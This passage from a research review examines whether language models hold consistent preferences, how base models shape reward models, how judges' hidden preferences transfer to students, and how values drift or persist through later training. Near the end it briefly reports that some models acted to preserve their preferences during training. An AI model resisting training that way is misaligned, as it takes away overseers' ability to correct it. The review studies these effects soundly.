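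A second list, of words for moral concepts, gave less clear results. The Gemma-based models ranked words for loyalty and sanctity higher both when asked for the best thing and when asked for the worst. They might tend to give those words high scores whatever the question.

The split between agency and communion existed before the reward models were trained. Christian and colleagues found it in the probabilities that the pretrained and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to the same words. They also used the mathematics behind DPO to work out what reward function would turn Gemma's chat model into Llama's. After they gave less weight to words that neither model was likely to use, "Freedom" had the highest reward and, apart from a formatting mark, "Love" had the lowest. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 chat models that they tested, and the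 gap tended to grow with model size.

To see whether feedback could remove the difference, the researchers trained reward models from the two small chat models, with identical settings and data. On about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork data set, the gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed early on, then levelled off about a third of the way through training without closing. They also trained on samples of 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a second data set. The source of the data made little difference, but the amount mattered, and the gap shrank substantially only with roughly 100,000 comparisons.

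That figure may not apply to other models or values. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen models favoured communion even more than those built on Gemma, and after 100,000 comparisons they still differed from both the others. A large gap also remained between Llama- and Gemma-based models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. But that team's training method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, which may have preserved its values too.

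Christian and colleagues used fixed seeds, so their training runs don't show how much the gap varies by chance. Ten public models show a similar pattern, though, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect. It is less certain how well a reward model's scores for one-word answers predict its scores for full-length ones, although earlier work by some of the same researchers found similar patterns in answers of several words.

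A plausible explanation is that few people giving feedback ever have to choose between freedom and love, so their comparisons don't determine that preference and it comes from the base model instead.

### From the reward model to the trained system

Base models also influence language models that never train on a reward model's scores. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two sets of example answers, with three seeds for each combination. They measured 32 cognitive biases by asking a question in a neutral form and in a form designed to trigger the bias. To test for anchoring, for instance, in one version they first asked the model whether it intended to allocate more than 74% to some purpose, then how much it would allocate.

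Changing the random seed sometimes changed a single bias a lot, from near zero in one run to strong in another. Across all 32 biases, the average variation was only slightly larger than on a test of knowledge. The overall pattern of biases depended more on the pretrained model than on the fine-tuning data. Itzhak and colleagues measured this with a silhouette score, which is 1 when groups are perfectly distinct and around 0 when they overlap. The score was 0.104 when they grouped the models by pretraining and 0.028 by fine-tuning data. Grouping by pretraining was better than chance, but 0.104 is still low, so models with the same base differed considerably. The two bases also had different architectures, which could account for some of the effect.

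Fine-tuning may bring out a bias whose direction depends on the base model, which would reconcile this result with the evidence that chat training gave Llama 3.1 its bias toward "no". The pretrained OLMo and T5 also showed little or no bias on the three measures that Itzhak and colleagues report for them, and much stronger biases after fine-tuning.

A reward model's quirks can also reach the trained system through scores that seem unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small language models write lists of invented words or numbers. The judge, a copy of the same model instructed or trained to love a particular animal, scored each list by how probable it found the text. The student model was trained only on its own lists and their scores. Kim and Choi compared pairs of runs with the same starting weights and prompts but judges that loved different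 animals.

In 17 of the 46 versions of the experiment that passed an initial check, the student's preferences shifted toward its judge's animal, after a statistical correction for the number of tests. When the researchers removed only the difference between the two judges' scores, the effect disappeared. The shifts were very small, with a typical one changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%. In several versions, the animals that the student actually named hardly changed.

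Transfer also required scores that suited the student. Kim and Choi detected no transfer from judges outside the student's model family. These judges' scores also varied with their favourite animal, but they favoured different lists from the judges in the student's family.

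## Do trained language models show one consistent ordering?

A language model will usually pick one of two outcomes when asked which it would prefer, so we can ask about many pairs and check whether one ordering fits its choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Utility Engineering* with 500 outcomes, including receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid hitting the Earth, and concluded that large models have coherent preferences that amount to a value system. Experiments from 2026 suggest that one ordering can predict which option a model usually picks, but not how often it picks it. They also suggest that these preferences may have little effect on how well a model does its work.

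### Fitting scores to choices

Mazeika and colleagues described two outcomes in each prompt, labelled A and B, and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They ran each prompt ten times and also swapped the options, because models sometimes favour one letter. They used the share of answers that favoured an outcome as the probability that the model would choose it.

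Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so the researchers asked about only a sample. After each round, they focused on pairs whose outcomes looked close in score and had appeared in few comparisons.

To turn choices into scores, they used a *Thurstonian model* instead of the Bradley–Terry formula. It assumes that the value of an outcome *x* varies from one choice to the next, following a bell curve with mean *μ_x* and variance *σ_x²*. The language model picks whichever outcome has the higher value at that moment, so

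$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

where *Φ(z)* is the chance that a draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below *z*. If the means are 1 apart and both variances are 0.5, the chance is about 84%. If both variances are 2, it is about 69%. The fit can therefore show that a model chooses more erratically about some outcomes than about others.

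Researchers usually test such a fit by its *held-out accuracy*. They set some pairs aside, fit the scores to the rest, and calculate the fraction of the set-aside pairs in which the model more often chose the outcome with the higher mean.

### What changes with scale

The models in *Utility Engineering* ranged from Llama and Qwen models with around a billion parameters to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2. (The main text gives the number of models as 23, but an appendix lists 33.) Models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, chose more decisively, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices better. They also had fewer cycles. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples of outcomes, but the largest models had cycles in less than 1% of them.

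Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but a model that was indifferent between all outcomes would have complete preferences and still choose each option half the time. A prompt that allows only "A" or "B" can't reveal a preferential gap. The fall in cycles is better evidence of an ordering, although many of the triples must be easy to rank. A model could rank a fall in poverty above a kayak, and a kayak above an asteroid strike, without having a detailed value system.

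They also tested whether the scores work like von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, where a lottery's score equals the average score of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Scores fitted to choices between sure outcomes need not match a model's attitude to gambles, so they had models compare lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, with other outcomes. The error shrank as models became more capable, including when models had to work out the probabilities themselves, for example for an election.

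Larger models also tended to score a situation by where it was likely to lead, as if they valued it as a means to an end. This pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, so that working hard made a promotion less likely.

GPT-4o chose between $1,000 now and a different sum one to 60 months later, and its choices closely fitted hyperbolic discounting. An agent that discounts this way can abandon its own plans, as in the gym membership example.

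### Exchange rates between lives

Mazeika and colleagues also used the scores to work out how models trade off lives in different countries. They fitted the curve *a* ln *N* + *b* to the utility of saving *N* people from each country, then calculated how many people from one country would have to be saved to match the utility of saving a given number from another. For GPT-4o, one life in Japan was worth roughly ten in the United States.

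A ratio like this can make a weak preference look strong. If two countries have the same *a*, the exchange rate between them is

$$e^{(b_1-b_2)/a}$$

If *a* is 0.25, the difference in *b* is 0.5, and the variances in the Thurstonian formula add up to 1, the exchange rate would be about 7.4 to 1. Yet given a choice between one person from each country, the model would save the person from the favoured country about 69% of the time. That would still be a serious bias, but a much milder one than the exchange rate suggests.

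### Always answering "A"

Even the best models in *Utility Engineering* sometimes gave the same letter whichever outcome it stood for. On pairs where they had no clear favourite, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how models express indifference when they have to pick. If they are right, averaging over both orders of the outcomes should turn these answers into even splits and make the utilities fit better, which it did for a wide range of models.

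This is a good reason to treat such pairs as even splits, but it doesn't explain the splits. The model may consider the outcomes equally good, it may be unable to compare them, or it may habitually answer "A" when the case for either outcome is weak. Slightly improving one outcome would help to distinguish equally good outcomes from ones the model can't compare, unless the habit was strong enough to hide the effect.

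Mazeika and colleagues also varied the language of the questions, their spelling and punctuation, their phrasing and the labels on the options. In a separate test, they put the questions after long passages about software problems. For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities remained highly correlated across these changes. But when outcomes differ greatly in value, a high correlation mostly reflects the large differences, so many outcomes with similar scores could still have changed order.

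### Strong stochastic transitivity

One set of scores also limits how often a model can make each choice. Suppose a model chooses A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time. *Strong stochastic transitivity* requires it to choose A over C at least 70% of the time. In general, whenever the first two probabilities are at least one half,

$$P(A \text{ over } C) \geq \max\{P(A \text{ over } B),\; P(B \text{ over } C)\}$$

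The idea is that A's lead over C includes both A's lead over B and B's lead over C, so it can't be smaller than either. The Bradley–Terry model is more exact. It multiplies the odds of 1.5 and about 2.33 to get 3.5, so the language model should choose A over C about 78% of the time.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* tests this condition on seven open-weight models: DeepSeek-R1 14B, GPT-OSS 20B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 31B, OLMo 3 7B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Qwen 3.6 35B. In four separate tasks, the models had to choose from each pair the funnier joke, the person a self-driving car should sacrifice, the US city with more people, or the isotope with the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items. The researchers used four versions of each prompt, showed every pair in both orders, and labelled the options with random letters.

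Some violations will occur by chance in any finite sample. To estimate how many, the researchers ranked items by their average win rate and fitted a curve on which a bigger lead in that ranking never makes an item less likely to win. They then simulated a thousand sets of choices from the curve. For nearly every combination of model and task, the real choices violated the condition more than chance would explain. This remained true when they analysed each prompt and each order separately, so differences between prompts or orders can't be the whole explanation.

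The violations varied greatly in size. The researchers measured how far the model's rate of choosing A over C fell below the required rate, averaged this shortfall over all triples, and subtracted the amount expected by chance. With the prompt and order fixed, the typical remaining shortfall ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities to about 9 points for OLMo 3 7B on moral dilemmas.

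The paper treats strong stochastic transitivity as a consequence of any model with one set of scores and random noise. But that holds only if the noise is the same for every item, and the Thurstonian model in *Utility Engineering* allows it to differ. For example, suppose A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0, and A has a variance of 9 while the others have a variance of 0.25:

| Pair | Chance of choosing the first | Minimum under strong stochastic transitivity |
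|---|---|---|
| A or B | 63% | – |
| B or C | 92% | – |
| A or C | 74% | 92% |

The condition fails even though the three means form a consistent ordering, so unequal noise could explain some of the violations. It can't explain a cycle, because the outcome with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. At least some of the violations were cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B usually sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

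### Several orderings in one model

The researchers suggest that a model may follow different orderings on different occasions. It has learned from text by millions of people with incompatible values, and often from many annotators. Mixing these orderings could produce cycles, just as combining three annotators' rankings did.

To test this idea, they fitted a *mixture model*. For each choice, it picks ordering *k* with probability *w_k*. It then chooses at random with probability *ε_k* and otherwise follows the Bradley–Terry formula with that ordering's own scores *s_k*:

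$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \sum_k w_k\left[\frac{\varepsilon_k}{2} + (1-\varepsilon_k)\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_k(i)-s_k(j))}}\right]$$

The fit could use up to five orderings. The table gives the effective number of orderings for each model and task. This number is 1 if one ordering accounts for all the choices, 2 if two orderings each account for half, and about 1.4 if two orderings have weights of 90% and 10%. An asterisk marks a fit that didn't converge reliably.

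| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.6* | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.5* | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 4.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 3.0* | 1.0 | 1.1 |

One ordering was enough in eight of the 28 cases. Six of those involved the two Gemma models, and the other two were OLMo 3 7B on half-lives and Qwen 3.6 35B on jokes. The researchers think models with little knowledge of half-lives may end up with one uninformative ranking, so a single ordering isn't necessarily well informed.

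A mixture has more adjustable numbers than a single ordering, so it could fit the data better without being more accurate. The researchers checked this by predicting choices on pairs they had left out. The mixture did at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry ordering in most cases, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives. The exact number of orderings is less certain, because the method worked well on artificial data with up to four orderings but less well with five.

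On the moral dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B tended to save children and pregnant women and to sacrifice executives and criminals. When the researchers fitted the same statistical model to people's answers, a similar ordering accounted for 59% of the choices, and an ordering that favoured law-abiding, high-status people such as doctors accounted for another 26%. Gemma 3 12B matched neither ordering, and its overall ranking had a correlation of only 0.06 with that of Gemma 4 31B. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities become more alike as the models become more capable, and suggested overlapping training data as the cause. But even closely related models can differ greatly in their values on a particular subject, as the two Gemma models did here.

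The factual tasks are a reason to be careful about calling these orderings values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two orderings that together accounted for 41% of its choices, but 41st in its main ordering. Denver is the 19th largest US city. These conflicting placements reflect confusion about Denver, and a model's answers to moral dilemmas could reflect confusion too. The researchers acknowledge that they have no independent evidence for the orderings they inferred, and that noise correlated across comparisons could look like a mixture of orderings.

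The mixture also leaves some of the inconsistency unexplained. It needed only one ordering to describe Gemma 4 31B's choices about moral dilemmas, half-lives and cities, yet the choices in all three domains violated strong stochastic transitivity by more than chance would explain. No single Bradley–Terry ordering can produce such violations, with or without random choices. One possible cause is that the model attends to different features in different comparisons, such as age in one dilemma and occupation in the next.

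### Why one ordering can still predict most choices

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted Thurstonian utilities to the choices of seven newer models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. The choices covered four domains: people of different religions, people from different countries, animals of different species, and political policies. The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 0.944 over the 28 combinations of model and domain, with a low of 0.889.

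This is compatible with a mixture of orderings. Suppose a model follows the ordering A, B, C 60% of the time and B, C, A the other 40%:

| Pair | Choice under A, B, C | Choice under B, C, A | Overall frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | A, 60% |
| B or C | B | B | B, 100% |
| A or C | A | C | A, 60% |

The single ordering A, B, C predicts the more frequent choice for every pair, so its accuracy is 100%. But strong stochastic transitivity would require the model to choose A over C every time. Accuracy depends only on which option the model chooses more often, whereas strong stochastic transitivity also depends on how often the model chooses it. The difference matters to users because each sees a single answer, which may come from the less common ordering.

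Zhou and Ackerman also elicited preferences at a *temperature* of zero. Temperature controls the randomness of a model's answers. At zero, the model always gives its most probable answer, so an option it would otherwise choose 60% of the time looks the same as one it would always choose. The models in the multiple-orderings study answered at their default temperatures, so their answers could vary.

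The outcomes probably contributed to the high accuracy as well. All of them except the policies specified how many people or animals would survive, and the models almost always preferred saving more members of the same group, which makes many of the choices easy to predict. Accuracy was lowest for policies, at 0.921.

High accuracy doesn't rule out cycles either. Every cycle contains at least one pair that the fitted ordering gets wrong. If the ordering gets 5.6% of pairs wrong, as many as 17% of triples could contain an error, since each triple has three pairs, and only those triples could be cycles. Zhou and Ackerman report that their models passed checks for transitivity, so the true share of cycles was probably much lower.

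Finally, a statistical test can detect departures from a single ordering even when they are too small to cause many wrong predictions. With 50 items, the test of strong stochastic transitivity uses 19,600 triples.

### When the wording decides

*Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied low-stakes choices by asking Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3.5 35B to choose between two numbers, two baby names or two fictional cities. For each kind of item, each model made 20,000 comparisons, covering 200 pairs in both orders with 50 wordings of a question such as "Which of these two names do you prefer?"

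All five models shared some strong preferences. They chose the larger of two numbers 70% to 79% of the time, and they favoured names popular among babies born in 2020 over names popular in 1960. The preference in the paper's title is less certain. "Bouba" and "kiki" are invented words that people tend to match with rounded and spiky shapes. The models chose names with more soft, "bouba" sounds 53% to 62% of the time, but one of three random rankings the researchers generated for comparison also placed such names higher 58% of the time.

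The order of the options sometimes mattered more than anything about the names. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first name listed 82% of the time. With fictional cities, GPT-5 Mini had the opposite bias and chose the first name only 39% of the time.

Small changes in wording strengthened some preferences and weakened others. Blumer and colleagues suggest that asking which item a model would "select first" might favour names that come earlier in the alphabet. Usually, though, they could not explain a wording's effect. Choices also depended on how a model had generated the options. When it listed fictional cities, it produced runs of names based on the seasons or on compass directions, and under many wordings it then preferred some of these categories to others.

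These results seem to conflict with the stable utilities that Mazeika and colleagues found across different phrasings. The two studies used different models, but I suspect the results differ mainly because Mazeika and colleagues compared outcomes that varied much more in importance. Rewording a question is unlikely to make a model prefer an asteroid strike to a kayak, but it can easily change a choice between two pleasant names. A model's ranking of outcomes may therefore be reliable at the extremes but depend on the prompt in the middle.

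### Estimating what someone else would pay

An AI assistant that books hotels has to estimate its user's preferences rather than choose for itself. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such estimates fit a single utility function.

Suppose one flight costs $300 and another costs $400. A model estimates that the user would pay up to $350 for the first and up to $500 for the second. The first flight is then worth $50 more to the user than it costs, and the second is worth $100 more. The price of the second could therefore rise by $50 before the user became indifferent between them. If we ask the model directly how much the price could rise, it should say $50. More generally, for items *x* and *y* with prices *p* and *q*, the direct answer should be

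$$[U(y)-q]-[U(x)-p]$$

where *U* is the most the user would pay.

A second check is whether the direct comparison between two flights equals the sum of two comparisons that go through a third.

Ford and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen 3.6 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 120B on flights, apartments and hotels. For each domain, they wrote three descriptions of what a user wanted. They asked every question 15 times and averaged the answers to reduce the effect of random variation.

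No model's estimates were fully consistent. For five of the six models, the researchers could reject a single utility function in all nine combinations of domain and description. For Qwen 3.6 27B, they could reject it in four. The Qwen model's errors on hotels were the largest of all, so the lower count doesn't show that it was the most consistent. Its answers may have varied too much for the test to reach a clear result.

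Even the best-fitting utility function left typical errors of about 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels. Most of the inconsistency came from asking in different ways. Depending on the model, comparing two offers directly gave a detectably different result from valuing each separately in 42% to 88% of cases. In 2% to 13% of cases, the two methods clearly favoured different offers, so an assistant could book a different hotel depending on how its developer phrased the question. Comparing two offers indirectly, through a third, produced smaller errors and rarely changed which offer was favoured.

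Ford and colleagues didn't test people on the same questions, so these figures don't show that models are less consistent than people, who also give inconsistent answers about what they would pay. They also assumed that an extra dollar always matters equally to the user, which is reasonable for small differences in price but less so for someone near the limit of their budget.

### Do stated preferences affect behaviour?

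Mazeika and colleagues checked whether models' utilities predict their answers to open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. This shows that the preferences aren't just a product of the "A" or "B" format, though the answers are still statements about hypothetical choices.

Zhou and Ackerman instead tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. They had their seven models write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical incidents, and translate passages from Chinese into English. Each prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won a competition. The outcome came from either the top third or the bottom third of that model's ranking. Three other language models then compared a piece written for a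 top-third outcome with one written for a bottom-third outcome, without being told what the prompts had promised.

Because a lack of any difference might have meant that the judges were insensitive, Zhou and Ackerman also tried other changes to the prompt:

| First prompt | Second prompt | Share of wins for the first |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Preferred outcome | Funding for care at a children's hospital | 48.6% |
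| Instruction to make a great effort | No such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

Preferred outcomes made no detectable difference. The uncertainty range for the 51.2% was 48.7% to 53.6%, so any average effect was probably small. The percentages exclude ties, which the judges as a group declared in just over half of the comparisons between preferred and less preferred outcomes. Larger differences in utility didn't lead to better work either, and letting the models reason before writing essays didn't change the result.

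An instruction to try harder improved the models' work, so they were able to do better. They also took account of what the sponsor would fund, at least when it was harmful. So the lack of an effect probably wasn't because the task was too easy or because the models ignored the promise.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices aren't evidence of desires that motivate a model, and that preferences its developers didn't intend aren't necessarily a safety concern. The experiment supports the first conclusion better than the second. A human translator can care a lot about which charity receives a donation and still translate every document equally well. Training may similarly teach a model to work equally well for any acceptable cause without changing which cause it would choose.

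Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted what advice they gave about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Preferences could therefore matter more when a system's job is to choose or advise. For example, a model that ranks some nationalities above others might translate equally well for all of them but still give biased advice about where to send aid.

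## What happens to learned preferences when training continues?

A language model goes through several stages of training before its release, and developers often train it further afterwards. A preference from one stage might disappear in the next, survive unchanged, or affect what the model learns from the new data. These possibilities are hard to tell apart in a large language model because researchers rarely know everything that went into the earlier stages. Small agents trained from scratch are much easier to study.

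### Two goals in a maze

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find an object in an 8-by-8 grid maze. The agent sees the maze as an image and moves one square at a time. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and loses 0.1 for every other step. The layout changes each time, but the goal always has the same colour and shape. Three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring) make 12 possible goals.

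The researchers trained one agent on each goal for 3 million steps. They then made copies of each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on one of the eight red or black goals. This produced 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two, or 108 in total.

To measure preferences, they put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. A new colour and two new shapes brought the number of objects to 24, which makes 276 pairs. Each agent faced each pair in 100 mazes.

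These agents' choices between two unfamiliar objects came close to fitting one ordering, even though nothing in training had taught them what to do with such objects. Bradley–Terry scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairs predicted, with 89.73% accuracy, which object it would reach more often in the remaining pairs. That figure is an average over a larger set of 297 agents, some of which had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. It excludes near-ties, where the agent's choices differed by less than 10 percentage points.

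The agents did not always learn the preferences a designer would expect. An agent trained on red crosses mainly learned to seek crosses, while an agent trained on red diamonds mainly learned to seek red objects. Either habit earns full reward in training, but in a new maze an agent might skilfully navigate to a blue cross when its designer wanted something red.

This is an example of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system keeps its skills in an unfamiliar situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers didn't intend. It can happen even if the reward function is correct. The training mazes don't distinguish a preference for crosses from a preference for red crosses, so the result depends on what the network learns most easily. These networks generally learned more about shape than colour, and crosses had the strongest effect. Black had the weakest, perhaps because the walls were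 black too.

### What the second stage leaves in place

An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although it also came to value crosses. Across the agents trained in two stages, colours and shapes that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than they would have without the first stage. The second stage did not push the agents to lose these preferences, because its mazes contained no blue diamonds and so liking them did not reduce their reward.

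When the two goals shared a feature, the old preference interfered with learning the new one. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses came to value red even more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses did. It was already heading for red things, so it had less to gain from learning about the shape. Psychologists call a similar effect *blocking*. An animal that has learned that a light predicts food learns little about a sound that later accompanies the light.

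The order of training mattered when the goals shared a colour or shape. Crosses in particular often counted for much less if they came second in training. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young also developed a way to predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone, which they call *latent policy gradients*. The agents' networks have 4.8 million parameters. The method replaces them with just 10 hidden numbers, called latent variables, and simulates how training would change those numbers:

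1. Describe each object by a list *φ* of 10 features (four colours and six shapes), with a 1 for the object's colour, a 1 for its shape and zeros elsewhere.
2. Give the object the value *v = φ · Sw*, where *w* contains the latent variables. The matrix *S* captures how readily agents learn about each feature and how much learning about one feature affects another.
3. Turn values into choices. The chance of reaching an object is *e^v* divided by the sum of *e^v* over all the objects in the maze plus 1, where the 1 stands for reaching nothing.
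4. Simulate the first stage of training by repeatedly adjusting *w* to increase the chance of reaching the goal, with a small bonus for randomness.
5. Start the next stage from the values of *w* that the previous one produced.
6. Compare the predicted choices with those of the real agents, adjust *S*, the size of the bonus and the starting value of *w*, and repeat.

All the agents share the same 57 adjustable numbers. For a maze with only the goal in it, the quantity that step 4 increases is

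$$J = p + \tau\left[-p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)\right], \qquad p = \frac{e^v}{1+e^v}$$

where *p* is the chance of reaching the goal and *τ* sets the size of the bonus. Differentiating *J* with respect to *p* gives 1 − *τv*. Multiplying by the effect of *v* on *p*, and then by the effect of *w* on *v*, gives the direction in which training moves the latent variables:

$$\nabla_w J = (1-\tau v)\,p(1-p)\,S^T\phi$$

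This is zero when *v* equals 1/*τ*, so each stage raises the value of its goal to 1/*τ* and then stops. If training runs to that point, the result is

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{1/\tau - v}{\lVert S^T\phi\rVert^2}\,S^T\phi$$

where *v* is the goal's value at the start of the stage. Geometrically, this is the smallest change to *w* that gives the goal its target value. An agent that already values the goal highly has little left to learn.

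A simplified case shows how the method explains why old preferences persist, why new ones are weaker and why order matters. Suppose agents learn about every feature equally easily, the features don't affect each other, all values start at zero, and the target value is 2. Training on red diamonds makes red and diamonds worth 1 each. A red cross is then already worth 1 because it is red, so a second stage on red crosses only has to add 1 more, which it splits evenly between red and crosses.

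| Training | Value of red | Value of diamonds | Value of crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red crosses only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamonds, then red crosses | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red crosses, then red diamonds | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The agent in the middle row has finished training on red crosses, but it values a red diamond at 2.5 and a red cross at 2. In a maze with both, it would choose the red diamond about 62% of the time when it reached either. If the goals were a blue diamond and a red cross, all four features would end up with a value of 1, whichever goal the agent trained on first.

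Some features matter more than others in the real agents. In the fitted version of *S*, training on red crosses puts about two thirds of the value on shape, while training on red diamonds puts less than half on shape. This matches the agents' different habits.

Brown and Young compared the full method with versions that used less of the training history. The table shows how often each version correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would prefer, again leaving out near-ties.

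| Information about training | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Last stage only | 71.7% |
| Every stage, ignoring the order | 78.6% |
| Every stage, in order | 79.0% |

Earlier training clearly matters, but accounting for the order of the stages makes the method's predictions only slightly more accurate. Order effects may be small on average, since they arise mainly when the goals share a feature, or the method may capture them poorly. In a stronger test, the method was fitted only to agents with one stage of training and then used to predict agents with two. Its error was about half that of a uniform guess.

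The researchers trained each agent with only one random seed, so some of the differences between agents may be due to chance. They also tested only one kind of network and at most two stages of training. Their method assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, but the things a language model ranks may not have such a simple list of features. Still, the maze experiments suggest that preferences can persist because later training has little effect on those that don't reduce the system's reward.

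### Value drift in language models

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) follows four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, through supervised fine-tuning and preference training. It defines *value drift* as a change in the values a model expresses during training.

They measured these values with 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration, abortion and climate change. At each checkpoint, a model answered every question five times. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral toward the topic, and the researchers averaged these probabilities. When two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand, they agreed with GPT-4o on 92%. The method measures what a model says about an issue, which may differ from how it acts.

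Supervised fine-tuning changed these stances quickly, and the direction depended on the data. Training Llama 3 3B on WildChat, a data set of conversations between people and GPT-3.5, raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points, and the change was almost complete after 9% of the training steps. Training it instead on Alpaca, a data set of synthetic examples of a model following instructions, raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 1 point and that of a supportive answer by 15 points.

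About 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral on immigration, while 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive, though neither data set was meant to teach a model what to think about the subject. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that WildChat's neutrality comes from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. If so, the models trained on WildChat learned that tendency along with how to hold a conversation. In the previous comparison of OLMo and T5, the pattern of cognitive biases depended more on pretraining, but fine-tuning data may have more influence over opinions that a model states openly.

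### Why preference data often changes little

The researchers then trained the models on two widely used sets of comparisons, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They tried three algorithms:

- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning method in RLHF, which uses a separate reward model.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO).
- SIMPO, a relative of DPO that does without the frozen copy of the starting model and aims for a fixed lead for the preferred answer.

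Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference training caused little or no value drift. Their figures support the weaker claim that it usually changed the models' stances less than supervised fine-tuning on WildChat did. On abortion, training on UltraFeedback raised the probability of a supportive answer by only 5 to 11 points, depending on the algorithm. But on climate change, it raised that probability by 20 points with PPO and 27 with SIMPO, more than the 15-point shift on immigration from fine-tuning on Alpaca.

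The effect is probably smaller because most comparisons contain little information about values. The preferred and rejected answers in these data sets usually take similar positions and differ in length, tone or style. If both answers support immigration, marking one as better doesn't indicate which side the model should take.

To test this explanation, the researchers built a data set in which the two answers to each prompt always disagreed. For each of 9,453 prompts, another language model, Qwen2.5 72B, wrote one answer that supported a value and one that opposed it. The supportive answer was always the preferred one in one version of the data and always the rejected one in the other.

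When the data favoured answers supporting immigration, DPO raised Llama 3 3B's support for it by 53 points, SIMPO raised it by 15, and PPO didn't change it. When the data favoured opposing answers, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition, and PPO reduced support by 2 points.

The formula for the optimal policy under RLHF helps explain why DPO moved the model less when the data went against its existing stance. A given difference between the scores of two answers multiplies the odds of choosing one over the other by a fixed factor. If the difference is 2 and the penalty strength *λ* is 1, the odds are multiplied by about 7.4. A model that started by giving the preferred stance half the time would then give it about 88% of the time. A model that started at 10% would reach only about 45%, so feedback that reinforces one stance can fail to reverse another.

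The large difference between PPO's and DPO's results on the same data is harder to explain. In theory, both have the same optimal policy if the penalties are equally strong and the reward model fits perfectly. The difference must therefore come from the penalty settings, errors in the reward model, or training that stopped before reaching the optimum. The penalty was at least part of the cause, because PPO produced larger drifts when the researchers weakened it. A developer can change a model's values by changing the algorithm or its settings, even if the feedback stays the same.

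A model's own behaviour may also affect whether its preferences change. Greenblatt and colleagues reported in 2024 that some models acted to preserve their preferences during training.

### A preference for cheese and a preference for America

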